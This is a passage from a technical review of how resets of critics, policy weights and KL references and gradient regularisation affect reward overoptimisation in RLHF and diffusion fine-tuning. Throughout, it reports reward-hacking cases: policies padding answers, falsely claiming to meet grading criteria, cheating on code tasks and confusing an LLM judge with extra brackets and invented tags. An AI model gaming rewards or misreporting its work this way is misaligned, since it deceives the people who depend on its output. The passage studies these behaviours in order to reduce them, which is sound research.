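Some evidence suggests that the pattern of updates matters. Zhang and colleagues also ran DDPO at a lower learning rate, with 100 updates per epoch instead of 2. It learned faster but generalised worse across rewards. DDPO has no critic, so a critic can't explain the difference.

However, the rival explanation doesn't predict the order of the four conditions. Full and active resets should disturb the policy's updates by about the same amount, but they had opposite effects. Update size might explain part of the resets' effects, but something else, possibly chance, must explain the difference between full and active resets.

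Engineers could test the idea without resetting any neurons by subtracting a constant from the critic's prediction every 10 epochs and letting it recover. If that alone reduced overoptimisation, restored plasticity would not be needed to explain the effect. They could also rescale the policy's rewards so that all four conditions have the same average and spread. If active resets still helped, update size would be a much less likely cause.

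### One seed and three substitute judges

The study lists a single random seed, 42. Its main claim depends on the order of four training curves, and one run of each can't show how much that order would vary between seeds. In the coding experiments described earlier, the same settings produced an exploit in one of three runs. Five runs of each condition would be much more convincing.

The study's other results are firmer, but mostly concern TDPO as a whole. Both TDPO and TDPO-R generalised better than DDPO and AlignProp to the other reward models. This also held for eight animals absent from training and for more complicated prompts such as "Four wolves in the park". These comparisons support using a separate reward for each denoising step more than they support resets.

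The study's three judges, ImageReward, PickScore and HPSv2, all learned from human preferences and have flaws too. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that such rewards each capture only some aspects of quality, which leaves them open to exploitation. *Follow-Your-Preference* (2025), a study of filling in missing parts of pictures, found that HPSv2 gives higher scores to bright light, rich detail and vivid colours, while PickScore gives higher scores to dim light, simple compositions and muted colours. A generator that exploits Aesthetic Score by adding sunlight could therefore also score higher on HPSv2. PickScore would be less likely to reward the added sunlight, so it helps that the team compared the reset conditions using all three judges.

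The original study of TDPO-R used no human judges. However, Lamba, Ravish and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling*, write that TDPO-R produced better human-rated pictures for the same gain in reward. They also describe the primacy bias as lying in the reward model's neurons, but the resets changed only the critic.

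### Work since 2024

Nobody seems to have published a repeat of the four-way comparison. Another survey, *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (2024), presents TDPO-R as a remedy for overoptimisation but adds no new test of it.

*Test-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models without Reward Over-Optimization*, an independent study by Kim, Kim and Park (2025), included TDPO among its baselines, but not the version with resets. The study's own method doesn't train the generator, so the generator's plasticity can't have played any role in its results. The method produces several candidate pictures at once and, as the noise clears, keeps those that have high predicted rewards and remain plausible under the original model. It matched or beat the fine-tuning methods on the target score while keeping good scores from reward models it hadn't optimised.

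Many newer methods have no critic to reset. The follow-up by Zhang and colleagues estimates a reward for each denoising step without training another network. Lamba and colleagues describe several image and video methods based on GRPO, which doesn't need a critic either.

*VARD* (2025) still guides the generator with predicted values, but adds a KL penalty. It found that methods without the penalty tended to overfit their training reward and often scored much lower on HPSv2. This result supports the KL penalty more strongly than Zhang and colleagues' comparison did, although the two studies tested different methods.

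A well-equipped university lab should be able to replicate the reset experiment. Zhang and colleagues released their code and ran TDPO on eight A100 GPUs. Repeating the four conditions with five seeds each would take 20 training runs.

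## Does returning a policy to earlier weights reduce exploitation?

A chatbot's policy can return to its own earlier weights instead of random ones, and this seems to reduce overoptimisation. The best evidence is an experiment with a gold reward model, in which restarting from the SFT checkpoint worked better than continuing from the latest policy. However, none of the experiments on exploitation measured plasticity, and returning to earlier weights also changes several other things.

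### How Elastic Reset works

Noukhovitch, Lavoie and colleagues adapted the resets that Nikishin and colleagues had used for game and robot agents to language models in *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023). Their method had no replay buffer to relearn from, so they kept the critic and returned the policy to weights from which it could recover quickly.

The method stores a second set of weights, a moving average of the policy. After every update,

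θ̄ ← ηθ̄ + (1 − η)θ

where θ is the policy, θ̄ is the average and η is slightly below one. At regular intervals, the algorithm makes two replacements:

θ ← θ̄, then θ̄ ← θ₀

Here θ₀ is the initial model, such as the SFT checkpoint. The policy returns to the average of its weights, and that average returns to the initial model so that the average doesn't slowly drift away with the policy. The critic and the reward model don't change.

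It is less clear how far back this takes the policy. In the team's first experiment, η was 0.99 and resets came every 23,000 steps. If the average updates at every step, as the algorithm specifies, the initial model's share of it falls to 0.99^23,000, or about 10⁻¹⁰⁰, before the next reset. The policy would then return only to a blend of its weights from the last few hundred steps, and resetting the average would make no difference. If the average updated less often, the policy would go back much further. In the second experiment, updating the average once per epoch with η = 0.995 would leave it 92% initial model after the 17 epochs between resets.

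### Results on three tasks

In the first task, a translation game, one network translated French into English and another translated that English into German. The team trained both on pairs of French and German sentences, so the English could become strange as long as the German was good. The team measured the damage to the English with BLEU, which scores a translation by the words and phrases it shares with human translations.

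In the second task, GPT-2, a small language model, completed film reviews, and a sentiment classifier rewarded positive ones. The team measured the damage by the model's perplexity on real reviews, which is lower when a model predicts the text better. In the third task, a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model answered technical questions from the website Stack Exchange, and a reward model trained on users' votes scored its answers. The team measured its perplexity and its score on HumanEval, a set of hand-written programming problems.

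| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | Standard training with a KL penalty | Elastic Reset |
|---|---|---|---|
| German translation (BLEU) | 23.8 | 33.2 | 32.9 |
| English in the middle (BLEU) | 36.2 | 30.8 | 36.3 |
| Film reviews, sentiment | 0.489 | 0.596 | 0.611 |
| Film reviews, perplexity | 32.45 | 33.45 | 33.32 |
| Technical answers, gain in reward | 0 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| Technical answers, perplexity | 4.43 | 4.62 | 4.57 |
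| HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt | 11.0% | 7.8% | 11.0% |

The clearest result is in translation, where the English score fell to 29.6 without a KL penalty or resets. The penalty recovered about one point of that loss, while Elastic Reset recovered all of it and lost only 0.3 points in German. Mixing in the original French–English training also protected the English score, but the German score reached only 32.2.

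The methods' final scores on film reviews differed by only 0.015 in sentiment and 0.13 in perplexity, less than the uncertainties for standard training (0.02 and 0.40). The team relies more on curves of reward against perplexity over the whole run, where Elastic Reset had lower perplexity at every level of reward. Elastic Reset also worked about as well without a KL penalty as standard training did with its best penalty.

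On technical questions, standard training lowered the model's HumanEval score by almost a third, while Elastic Reset did not lower it. The uncertainties of 0.06 and 0.09 in the reward gains reflect disagreement between reward models, not variation between training runs.

The timing of the resets favours Elastic Reset in the final scores. The last reset in the translation game came 4,000 steps before the end of a 50,000-step run, so the policy had little time to drift again. However, the English also stayed above its previous low after the first reset, much earlier in the run.

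### Which of the two resets matters?

The team tested each reset separately on film reviews, and the full method beat either one alone. At low rewards, returning the policy to an average that was never reset worked better than returning it straight to the initial model, because the policy kept more of what it had learned. The reverse was true at high rewards, because the policy drifted less when it was returned to the initial model.

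In the translation game, resetting the average made almost no difference. The German and English scores were 32.9 and 36.3 without the reset, and 33.0 and 36.3 with it. The calculation above predicts this if the average moves at every step, but the film-review result is harder to explain that way.

Returning the French–English network fully to its initial weights gave worse results, with scores of 32.5 in German and 33.3 in English. If the benefit came only from erasing what the network had learned, a full return should have protected the English best. This may be because the German translator had adapted to the strange English and then trained the restored network to produce it, much as an old critic can train a restored policy to repeat an exploit.

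Noukhovitch and colleagues think noisy training causes much of the drift and averaging the weights removes some of that noise. This explanation doesn't involve plasticity. When they tracked the average weights of an ordinary run without resetting the policy to them, the averaged model also had a better balance of reward and perplexity than the policy.

They also think the critic improves during training, so a policy that restarts with the improved critic reaches high reward more directly. In a test on film reviews, a critic that kept learning led to less drift at the same reward than a frozen one. But the clearest result came from the translation game, where the algorithm used a running average of past rewards instead of a critic, so a better critic can't explain that result.

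### Did exploitation fall?

Noukhovitch and colleagues acknowledge that they judged the policies by the same reward model that training maximised, which could hide overoptimisation. They wanted a gold reward model but knew of no openly available benchmark with one. For the technical questions, they trained two more reward models from different random seeds and averaged the scores of all three. The three models are similar, so they may share flaws such as a preference for long answers.

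A higher reward at the same KL divergence could therefore mean that Elastic Reset exploits the reward model more efficiently. HumanEval is independent of the reward model, but it measures whether the chatbot can still program, and a chatbot that pads every answer might still program well. The translation game gives better evidence because the English can be checked separately against human translations. But in that game the network was damaging its English, which the reward ignored, rather than finding answers that a learned reward model overrates.

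### Restarting in every round

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, did use a gold reward model. In iterated RLHF, developers run RLHF several times, each time training a new reward model on comparisons of the latest policy's answers.

The policy had 410 million parameters, the proxy reward models had 70 or 160 million, and the gold reward model had 7 billion. Each of the four rounds used comparisons on 1,000 instructions, followed by 6,000 training steps. The KL penalty had a weight of only 0.0001, so it did little to constrain the policy. The team ran most conditions with eight seeds.

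They tried three ways to start each new round. The policy could return to the SFT checkpoint, continue from its latest weights, or start from an interpolation:

new start = (1 − η) × previous start + η × latest policy

Starting the policy from the SFT checkpoint was the most robust option, and it worked best when the reward model was trained on all the comparisons collected so far. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score stayed positive even at high KL divergence.

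Continuing from the latest policy worked worst. The policy overoptimised in each of the first two rounds, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the last two rounds. A policy that was reset to the SFT checkpoint, with comparisons chosen in the same way, improved in every round.

Interpolation steadily improved runs on average but didn't rescue those that had overoptimised badly. It worked better with the larger reward model. Wolf and colleagues suggest that a larger reward model guides recovery better and leads to less overoptimisation in the first place.

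The second round gives the cleanest comparison of the three conditions. Their first rounds are the same, so if they use the same data method, their second-round reward models are equivalent and the conditions differ mainly in their starting weights. In later rounds the reward models also differ, because each is trained on answers from a different policy.

Restarting the policy helps less if the new reward model is no better than the old one. In *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026) show that retraining the reward model on exploitative answers can reinforce the errors that the policy was exploiting. In their tests with small networks, this was especially likely when the reward model was too small to represent the true reward. In Wolf and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the proxy reward models became more accurate over the four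 rounds, so each restarted policy had a better reward to learn from.

### What going back costs

Restarting every round from the SFT checkpoint gives the policy only 6,000 steps per round to improve on it, and Wolf and colleagues warn that this limits its potential gains. For most of their methods, improvement slowed after three rounds. The restarts may have contributed, but the reward models had also become more accurate, so there was less left to correct.

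Elastic Reset loses less progress because it returns the policy to an average of its earlier weights. In the translation game, the German score still took up to 5,000 steps to recover after the first reset, about a fifth of the time between resets.

But continuing from trained weights sometimes performs worse than restarting. *Reasoning-Enhanced Self-Training for Long-Form Personalized Text Generation* (2025) trained models on their own selected outputs. A model that continued from a fine-tuned checkpoint reached only 96% of the performance of one that restarted from the base model. The paper suggests that patterns from the earlier training constrained the continued model.

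A strong KL penalty can impose a similar limit without a reset. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), a coding model trained without such a penalty cheated in 49.8% of its answers when given its training prompt. Increasing the penalty suppressed the cheating, but accuracy stayed within 3 percentage points of the untrained model's, so the penalty also prevented most of the useful learning.

### Averaging several policies

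In *WARP*, Ramé, Ferret and colleagues (2024) combined a partial return to earlier weights with averaging across policies. They trained two copies of the language model Gemma 7B on prompts in different orders, using a moving average of each policy's own weights as its KL reference. They then merged the two policies, moved the merged weights back toward the initial weights so that 30% of the change remained, and started the next round from the result.

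Ordinary averaging already moves policies back towards their starting point. If two policies start from the same weights and move equal distances at right angles to each other, which is roughly what the team observed, their average is only √(0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.71 times as far from the start as either policy. WARP's merging method keeps the full distance by multiplying each change by 0.71 instead of 0.5. It gave higher rewards than ordinary averaging but also a slightly higher KL divergence.

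The later step, which keeps only 30% of the change, reduces KL divergence more than reward. Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, give the standard approximation for a small change in weights, δ:

KL ≈ ½ δᵀFδ

where F describes how sensitive the policy's outputs are to its weights. Multiplying δ by 0.3 multiplies the KL divergence by 0.09. If the reward rises in proportion to δ, the policy keeps 30% of its gain in reward with only 9% of the divergence. Ramé and colleagues found the same general pattern in their experiments.

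Moving the policy partway back to its earlier weights could improve the true reward without restoring any plasticity. In the earlier example of Gao and colleagues' formula, the gold score had fallen back to zero at a KL divergence of about 148. Keeping 30% of the policy's change would reduce the divergence to about 13, where the same curve gives a gold score of 1.76, just below its peak. The approximation may be poor for such a large change, and the interpolated policy may not lie on the original curve. Even so, going back could have much the same effect as stopping training earlier.

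In side-by-side comparisons with Mixtral, another language model, a single policy with a moving KL reference scored 0.07 on a scale where 0.5 means a slight preference. WARP scored 0.13 after one round, 0.18 after three and 0.17 after five. Ramé and colleagues had no gold reward model because they trained the policies against the largest reward model they had. They warn that this reward model is accurate only near the SFT checkpoint, so the comparisons with Mixtral are better evidence than its scores.

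Averaging two policies should remove an exploit more readily if only one of them has learned it. Both policies used the same reward model, so if it overvalued length, both probably learned to write long answers. Averaging them might then do little to shorten the answers.

### Why might going back help?

Returning to earlier weights can restore plasticity, restore output diversity, erase learned exploits, or bring the policy closer to the data on which the reward model is accurate. Most of the experiments change all four at once.

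The policy's distance from the reward model's data probably matters when the reward model stays fixed, as it did in two of the Elastic Reset experiments. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) tested a remedy that corrects the reward model instead of resetting the policy. It repeatedly made the reward model more accurate on the policy's current answers, without collecting new comparisons. Training with these corrections reached a higher final reward than standard training, which stagnated.

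Distance explains Wolf and colleagues' results less well. By the second round, the reward model has already trained on the first policy's answers, so a policy that continues from the first one starts out writing answers like those the reward model has seen. Yet continuing gave the worst results. Distance might still contribute if an overoptimised policy's answers are so similar that the reward model learns little from comparisons between them.

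The direction of weight changes may also matter. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) used a short period of supervised training on clean data to identify trusted directions of change. Restricting reinforcement learning to those directions substantially delayed reward hacking. Returning to earlier weights reverses changes whether or not they follow trusted directions.

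The evidence for lost diversity is more direct. Wolf and colleagues found that a policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are, fell when it kept training from its latest weights. They attribute the low gold scores in later rounds to this drop. Reinforcement learning can reward only the answers that a policy writes. If a concise answer has a 10% chance of appearing, a group of eight answers will include at least one concise answer 57% of the time. If the chance is 0.1%, only 0.8% of groups will include one, so training will rarely reinforce the concise answer even if it is better.

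Dang, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models*, showed that earlier weights can restore this diversity. They averaged early and late checkpoints from supervised fine-tuning on mathematics problems. The averaged model solved more problems, both on its first attempt and when given several attempts. In later reinforcement learning, it reached higher accuracy with less data than either an early or a late checkpoint.

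Dang and colleagues also analysed a simple case with several equally good answers and one bad one. Without a KL penalty, standard algorithms eventually settle on a single good answer. With the penalty, REINFORCE keeps the good answers in their original proportions, so it can't restore diversity that was missing at the start. Their experiments rewarded correct answers, so they measured later learning and diversity but not exploitation.

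Lost diversity can look like lost plasticity. A policy that almost never writes concise answers will learn little from rewards for them, but it might learn quickly if engineers trained it directly on examples. If it learned slowly from those examples too, lost plasticity would be the more likely problem. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* describes Rejuvenation, a method that tries to repair damage from excessive supervised fine-tuning by merging the model with its base version and resetting selected neurons. Together, merging and resetting could restore both plasticity and diversity, so a better result wouldn't show whether plasticity or diversity mattered.

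Wolf and colleagues' design also can't separate lost diversity from a retained exploit. A policy that has overoptimised already favours the exploit and may rarely produce anything else. Returning it to the SFT checkpoint fixes both problems. To separate the possible causes, engineers could compare several ways of starting the second round:

| Start of the second round | What it mainly changes | What it leaves in place |
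|---|---|---|
| Latest policy with a new LoRA adapter | Capacity to learn | The policy's initial behaviour |
| Latest policy with more random sampling | Diversity of the answers it learns from | The policy's weights |
| Latest policy with a reward model corrected on its answers | Accuracy of the reward near the policy | The policy's weights and behaviour |
| SFT checkpoint | All four possible causes | The reward model |

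For the new adapter, researchers would first merge the old one into the main weights. A standard new adapter initially adds nothing to the output, so this works much like plasticity injection. If starting this way matched the SFT checkpoint's gold score, restored plasticity would be a convincing explanation. If none of the first three starts helped much, alone or together, erasing the exploit would be the more likely cause.

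### Choosing clean earlier weights

Returning to an earlier checkpoint helps only if that checkpoint doesn't already contain the problem. *OPD Before RL* (2026) trained models on science questions, with another language model grading their answers against a list of criteria. One model was first trained with supervised fine-tuning on a teacher's answers written to satisfy the criteria. During reinforcement learning, it increasingly claimed to have met the criteria without providing the required content.

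By step 600, a search for such phrases flagged 75.2% of this model's answers, compared with 1.7% for a model that had started with on-policy distillation. When the judge regraded the flagged answers and ignored unsupported claims, the first model's score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the other model's score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. Returning the first model to its SFT checkpoint would probably restore the conditions that led to the exploit.

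Filtering the fine-tuning data can prevent this. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), removing examples of cheating before supervised fine-tuning kept cheating near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78. The filtering required access to the true reward, but only once, before training.

Returning to a later checkpoint can also work if it was saved before the damage. *Self-Improvement Can Self-Regress* (2026) took checkpoints from a model whose performance had peaked at step 50 and collapsed by step 150, then trained each for 20 more steps. The run from the peak checkpoint ended with a success rate of 81%, while the run from the collapsed one ended at zero. However, if engineers have only a flawed proxy reward to guide their choice, the most exploitative checkpoint may look best.

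## Why can updating the KL reference help?

Partway through training, engineers can reset the KL penalty's reference model to the current policy. The reset doesn't alter the policy's weights, but it gives the policy room to change again. In the main experiment on this question, it raised the true reward of three out of four language models, even though in theory it weakens the penalty and should lead to more exploitation.

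The reason isn't settled. The leading explanation is that long training against each reference brings the policy to a region where the reward model is more accurate. None of the studies measured plasticity, so any link to it is an inference.

### The weights stay and the penalty restarts

Suppose the chatbot's policy has reached a KL divergence of 20 from the SFT checkpoint, with β = 0.05. The penalty subtracts 0.05 × 20 = 1 point from its reward, and grows if the policy moves further away. Resetting the reference to the current policy reduces both the divergence and the penalty's gradient to zero, so only the proxy reward drives the next update.

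Resetting the KL reference leaves the policy's weights unchanged, so it doesn't erase any learning, as returning the policy to earlier weights would. Dormant neurons also stay dormant and overgrown weights stay large, so a plasticity test would give the same result just before and just after the reset. The reset can restart a run that stalled because of the KL penalty, but not one whose network can no longer learn.

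### What ProRL resets

The method is named after ProRL ("prolonged reinforcement learning"), which a team at NVIDIA introduced in 2025. In a companion report, *Scaling Up RL* (2025), Liu, Diao and colleagues describe training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instruction-following. They reset both the KL reference and the optimiser when scores on held-out problems fell or stopped improving.

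They say that the two resets together restored stability, but give no separate reason for clearing the optimiser. A likely reason is that the optimiser's running averages still contain gradients from the old penalty. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, which proposed the same change of reference at about the same time, gives a similar reason for its own method. That method also replaces the reward model, after which the old averages are no longer useful.

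The NVIDIA team thinks the accumulated penalty was holding the model back, but this isn't clear because the penalty's weight was only 0.0001. At that weight, a KL divergence of 100 would add a penalty of 0.01, compared with a reward of 1 for solving a mathematics problem. The divergence sometimes spiked, which would make the penalty matter more. But the team always reset the reference and the optimiser together, so we can't tell from their results which one helped. Their rewards came mostly from automatic checks of answers, and they didn't measure exploitation.

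The off-policy study tested changing the KL reference separately from resetting the critic and optimiser, in a summarisation task with a gold reward model. Ordinary PPO training produced summaries that beat the reference summaries 59.6% of the time. Resetting the critic and optimiser raised this to 60.0%, while changing only the KL reference raised it to 67.5%. The critic reset is the standard treatment for lost plasticity, but it made almost no difference here. Each figure comes from a single run, but the gain from the new KL reference is large compared with the 2.7-point spread between PPO runs in the same study.

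### Why repeated resets should invite exploitation

The optimal policy under a KL penalty, described earlier, is unique, as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* notes. If π₀ is the original model and r is the proxy reward, fully optimising the first round gives

π₁ ∝ π₀ exp(r/β)

The next round uses π₁ as its reference, so

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π₀ exp(2r/β)

and after k rounds

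π_k ∝ π₀ exp(r/(β/k))

This is the optimal policy for one round with a penalty of β/k. Five rounds at β = 0.3 therefore have the same optimal policy as one round at β = 0.06.

Suppose the chatbot initially writes a concise answer with probability 0.9 and a padded one with probability 0.1. The reward model gives the concise answer 0 and the padded answer 1, and β = 0.5. Each round multiplies the odds of the padded answer by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4.

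| Round | Probability of the padded answer | KL divergence from the original model | KL divergence from that round's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.86 | 1.58 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 2.15 | 0.09 |

The best policy writes the padded answer 45% of the time without resets, however long training continues, and 98% of the time with two resets. The last column shows what the penalty measures, so engineers who watched only the penalty would see it shrink as the policy moved further from the original model.

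Errors can also build up from one reference to the next. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) argues that if noisy preferences have distorted a policy, using that policy as the next reference carries the distortion into the next objective, and later rounds may amplify it.

Zhang and Ba analysed a more gradual version, in which the reference is a moving average of the policy's weights. If the reward pushes steadily in one direction with gradient g, the gap between the policy and its reference settles at

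αg / (1 − η + αβλ)

where α is the learning rate, η is the averaging factor and λ measures how sensitive the outputs are to that direction. A fixed reference corresponds to η = 1. The gap is then g/(βλ), and the policy stops there. If η is below 1, the gap still settles but the reference keeps following, so the policy never has to stop. The penalty now limits how fast the policy moves rather than how far.

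In tests on answering questions with a search engine, updating the KL reference alone raised average accuracy from 31.2% to 34.8%. This shows that a looser KL constraint can help when the reward is reliable, but the result isn't evidence about reward exploitation.

### Higher true reward in summarisation

*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, contains the main test of exploitation. They used an 8-billion-parameter gold reward model to label 278,496 pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained policies with a variant of GRPO and, in one condition, reset the KL reference every 200 steps. The table shows how often each policy's summary scored higher than a reference summary under the gold reward model.

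| Training | Pythia 1B | Pythia 2.8B | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 17.8% | 25.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| GRPO, fixed reference | 62.2% | 68.5% | 54.1% | 82.5% |
| GRPO, reference resets | 78.1% | 76.4% | 70.2% | 82.0% |
| DPO, fixed reference | 45.9% | 68.0% | 48.5% | 71.6% |
| DPO, reference resets | 45.5% | 66.6% | 49.7% | 73.4% |

With GRPO, resets raised the win rate by about 16 points for Pythia 1B and Qwen 0.5B and by about 8 for Pythia 2.8B, but lowered it by half a point for Qwen 1.5B. Qwen 1.5B already had the highest win rate without resets, so it may have had less exploitation to prevent. The team doesn't report the spread between runs, so the half-point loss is weak evidence that resets hurt.

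In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with Pythia 1B, resetting the reference worked better than weakening the penalty. No fixed penalty they tried matched the gold score that resets achieved. They also kept the original reference and divided the penalty's weight by the round number, which gives the same series of optimal policies as resets. This schedule beat a fixed penalty but still scored lower than resets.

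They also compared a run with resets at β = 0.3 to a run without resets at β = 0.06. After 1,200 steps, the two had roughly the same proxy reward, but the run with resets had a clearly higher gold score. This advantage is hard to explain by slower training or early stopping.

This result is consistent with the derivation. If both runs had reached their shared optimum, they would produce each answer with the same probability and so have identical gold scores. At least one run must have stopped before reaching it, so the difference in scores must come from the path that training took.

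### Do long rounds lead to flatter regions?

Ackermann and colleagues think the route matters because it determines how flat a region the policy settles in. A region is flat if small changes to the policy's weights barely lower its average proxy reward, and sharp if they lower it a lot. They measured sharpness as the largest drop among 32 random changes.

Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a stray bracket, and the reward model scores that one 3 points higher. The answers are almost equally good, so the reward model must be wrong. A policy that relies on the bracket for its score is probably also in a sharp region, because a small change to its weights could remove the bracket and the extra points.

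The team turned the first part of this reasoning into a bound:

excess loss ≥ 2 [σ(K) − σ(Lδ)]² × P

The excess loss is how much worse the reward model predicts preferences than the true reward would. P is the probability that two of the policy's answers are within a distance δ of each other but differ by more than K in proxy reward. L limits how quickly the true reward can change with distance. If K = 3, Lδ = 0.5 and P = 10%, the excess loss is at least 2 × (0.953 − 0.622)² × 0.1, or about 0.022.

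The other part of the argument, that flat weights lead to fewer such pairs, rests on stronger assumptions. The proof assumes that actions are continuous and normally distributed, which isn't true of text. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on experiments where the proof doesn't apply.

In a run with Pythia 1B, the gradient's size spiked at the start of each round while the proxy reward climbed quickly. Once the reward levelled off, the gradient shrank, and so did sharpness and the reward model's error on the policy's current summaries. The next round therefore began with a more accurate reward model, so the team kept training well after the reward had stopped rising, whereas the NVIDIA team treated a plateau as a signal to reset. Longer rounds generally gave a better gold score for the same KL divergence, but 400 steps per round took too much computation, so they settled on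 200.

The pattern is a correlation within one kind of run. Lost diversity in the policy could also explain the smaller gradients, because GRPO assigns zero advantage to answers that all score the same. But lost diversity wouldn't obviously make the reward model more accurate, so the drop in the reward model's error is the best evidence for the flatness explanation.

### Resets without a reward model

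Direct preference optimisation (DPO) can partly test this account because it has a reference model but no reward model. It trains the policy on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Each pair's gradient is proportional to σ(−m), where m is β times the increase in the log-odds of the preferred answer over the rejected one, measured from the reference model. When m is 4, this factor is 0.018. Resetting the reference to the current policy returns m to zero and raises the factor to 0.5, which makes the pair's gradient about 28 times as large.

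Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues used this idea before ProRL in *Learn Your Reference Model for Real Good Alignment* (2024), which proposed trust-region DPO. Their method either copies the policy into the reference at fixed intervals or blends in a share of it at every step. They argue that ordinary DPO can keep lowering the probability of both answers in a pair, which shifts probability to text outside the training data. This becomes hard to reverse as the loss flattens, and updating the reference restores the loss's curvature.

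Copying the policy into the reference raised the length-corrected win rate of a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters from 18.2% to 27.7% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat benchmark. At high KL divergence, their policies also kept better ratings than ordinary DPO for qualities such as helpfulness. GPT-4 was the judge throughout, and the 18.2% came from an earlier paper whose set-up they followed.

Their gains were much less consistent on summarisation. With a Pythia model of 2.8 billion parameters, periodic copying beat ordinary DPO in 47.4% of comparisons and lost in 42.0%. With 12 billion parameters, it won 42.0% and lost 45.6%. These results are closer to those of Ackermann and colleagues, who found changes between −1.4 and +1.8 points across their four models.

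Ackermann and colleagues suggest that DPO gains little from resets because it has no reward model with sharp peaks to avoid. That fits their theory, but DPO also learns from a fixed set of answers, while GRPO keeps generating new ones. Either difference could explain why resets helped only GRPO.

### Penalising the gradient directly

If flatness is what helps, engineers could aim for it without resets. Ackermann and colleagues did this with gradient regularisation, which maximises

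average proxy reward − γ‖∇J‖²

where J is the average proxy reward, ∇J is its gradient with respect to the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the penalty. Computing the penalty's own gradient exactly would be expensive, so they estimate it from two ordinary gradients. They compute the gradient g₁ of the training loss, shift the weights by εg₁, compute a new gradient g₂, and update the original weights with

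g₁ + γ(g₂ − g₁)/ε

If a single weight is at 1 in a valley where the loss is 5w², its gradient g₁ is 10. With ε = 0.001, the weight shifts to 1.01 and g₂ = 10.1. With γ = 0.01, the update uses 10 + 0.01 × 0.1/0.001 = 11, which is 10% more than usual. In a flatter valley where the loss is 0.5w², the correction is only 1%. The correction is therefore largest in the directions where the loss curves most.

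The team tested it on AlpacaFarm, a set of chatbot instructions, and used GPT-4.1 Nano both to label the training pairs and to judge the results. Reference resets worked much less well here than in summarisation.

| Training | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Qwen 2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| No penalty | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty, fixed reference | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
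| KL penalty, reference resets | 17.4% | 27.1% | 49.2% |
| Gradient regularisation | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

They repeated the 1.5B experiment with two more SFT checkpoints and reward models. On average across all three, resets won 30.6% of comparisons, the fixed reference 30.4% and gradient regularisation 32.6%. Resets did best only with the most accurate reward model, winning 42.4% against 38.5% for the fixed reference and 40.2% for gradient regularisation. That fits the derivation, since loosening the penalty is safest when the reward is good. Shorter training may also have limited the benefit of resets, as the 0.5B and 3B runs lasted at most 500 steps, enough for only two full rounds of the usual 200 steps.

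The clearest exploitation occurred on mathematics problems marked by a small language model. The judge was given the correct answer, but the policies learned to confuse the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. Without any penalty, a 1.5-billion-parameter policy's real accuracy fell from 37.5% to 1.9%. It reached 55.5% with a KL penalty and 67.8% with gradient regularisation. A 0.5-billion-parameter policy, averaged over three runs, reached 20.7% without a penalty, 24.2% with the KL penalty and 41.0% with gradient regularisation. The team didn't tune the strength of either penalty for these tasks, and gradient regularisation used a higher learning rate, so its lead over the KL penalty is less certain than its lead over no penalty.

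Gradient regularisation also helped when a fixed rule checked the answers. The 0.5-billion-parameter policy reached 56.2% with it, compared with 52.1% without a penalty and 44.2% with the KL penalty. The gradient-regularised policy earned slightly less of the separate reward for correct formatting, which suggests that the other policies were optimised too much for the easier reward.

In a summarisation run, strong gradient regularisation reduced the reward model's error below its starting level, which neither a KL penalty nor reference resets did. This is good evidence that gradient regularisation steers policies towards answers the reward model scores accurately, but it doesn't prove that resets work in the same way. In smaller summarisation tests with Pythia 1B, the best result with gradient regularisation was 58.4%, far below the 78.1% with resets. The training lengths may have differed,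 so the gap isn't conclusive, but resets may have a benefit that flatness doesn't capture. One possible benefit, which Ackermann and colleagues mention, is that a new reference keeps the policy near the good region it has just found, while a weaker penalty towards the original model doesn't.

These results also make it harder to treat small gradients as a sign of lost plasticity, because here small gradients accompanied a more accurate reward model. A policy's gradient can be small because the policy has little left to gain on its current task, and such a policy may still learn a new task quickly. Nobody tested whether gradient regularisation changes how quickly a policy learns a new task.

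### Flat but wrong

A reward model can also be wrong over a wide, smooth region. Ackermann and colleagues warn that gradient regularisation may favour such regions and could even cause reward hacking there, while the small gradient would make training look healthy. They did not observe this and knew of no proxy reward that behaves this way.

A preference for long answers could be an exploit without a sharp reward peak. Suppose the reward model adds a point for every 500 extra tokens. An additional sentence of 25 tokens raises the score by only 0.05, so similar answers get similar scores. A chatbot that always wrote close to its length limit would lose little reward if its weights changed slightly. Gradient regularisation would therefore not push it away from long answers, and each reference reset would let it drift further towards them.

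The chatbot and summarisation experiments could hardly have revealed this problem, because their listed settings limited outputs to 106 tokens. Repeating them with a limit of several thousand tokens and a reward model known to overvalue length would show whether resets still raise the true reward when the flaw is smooth.

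## Does a policy that has lost plasticity exploit less?

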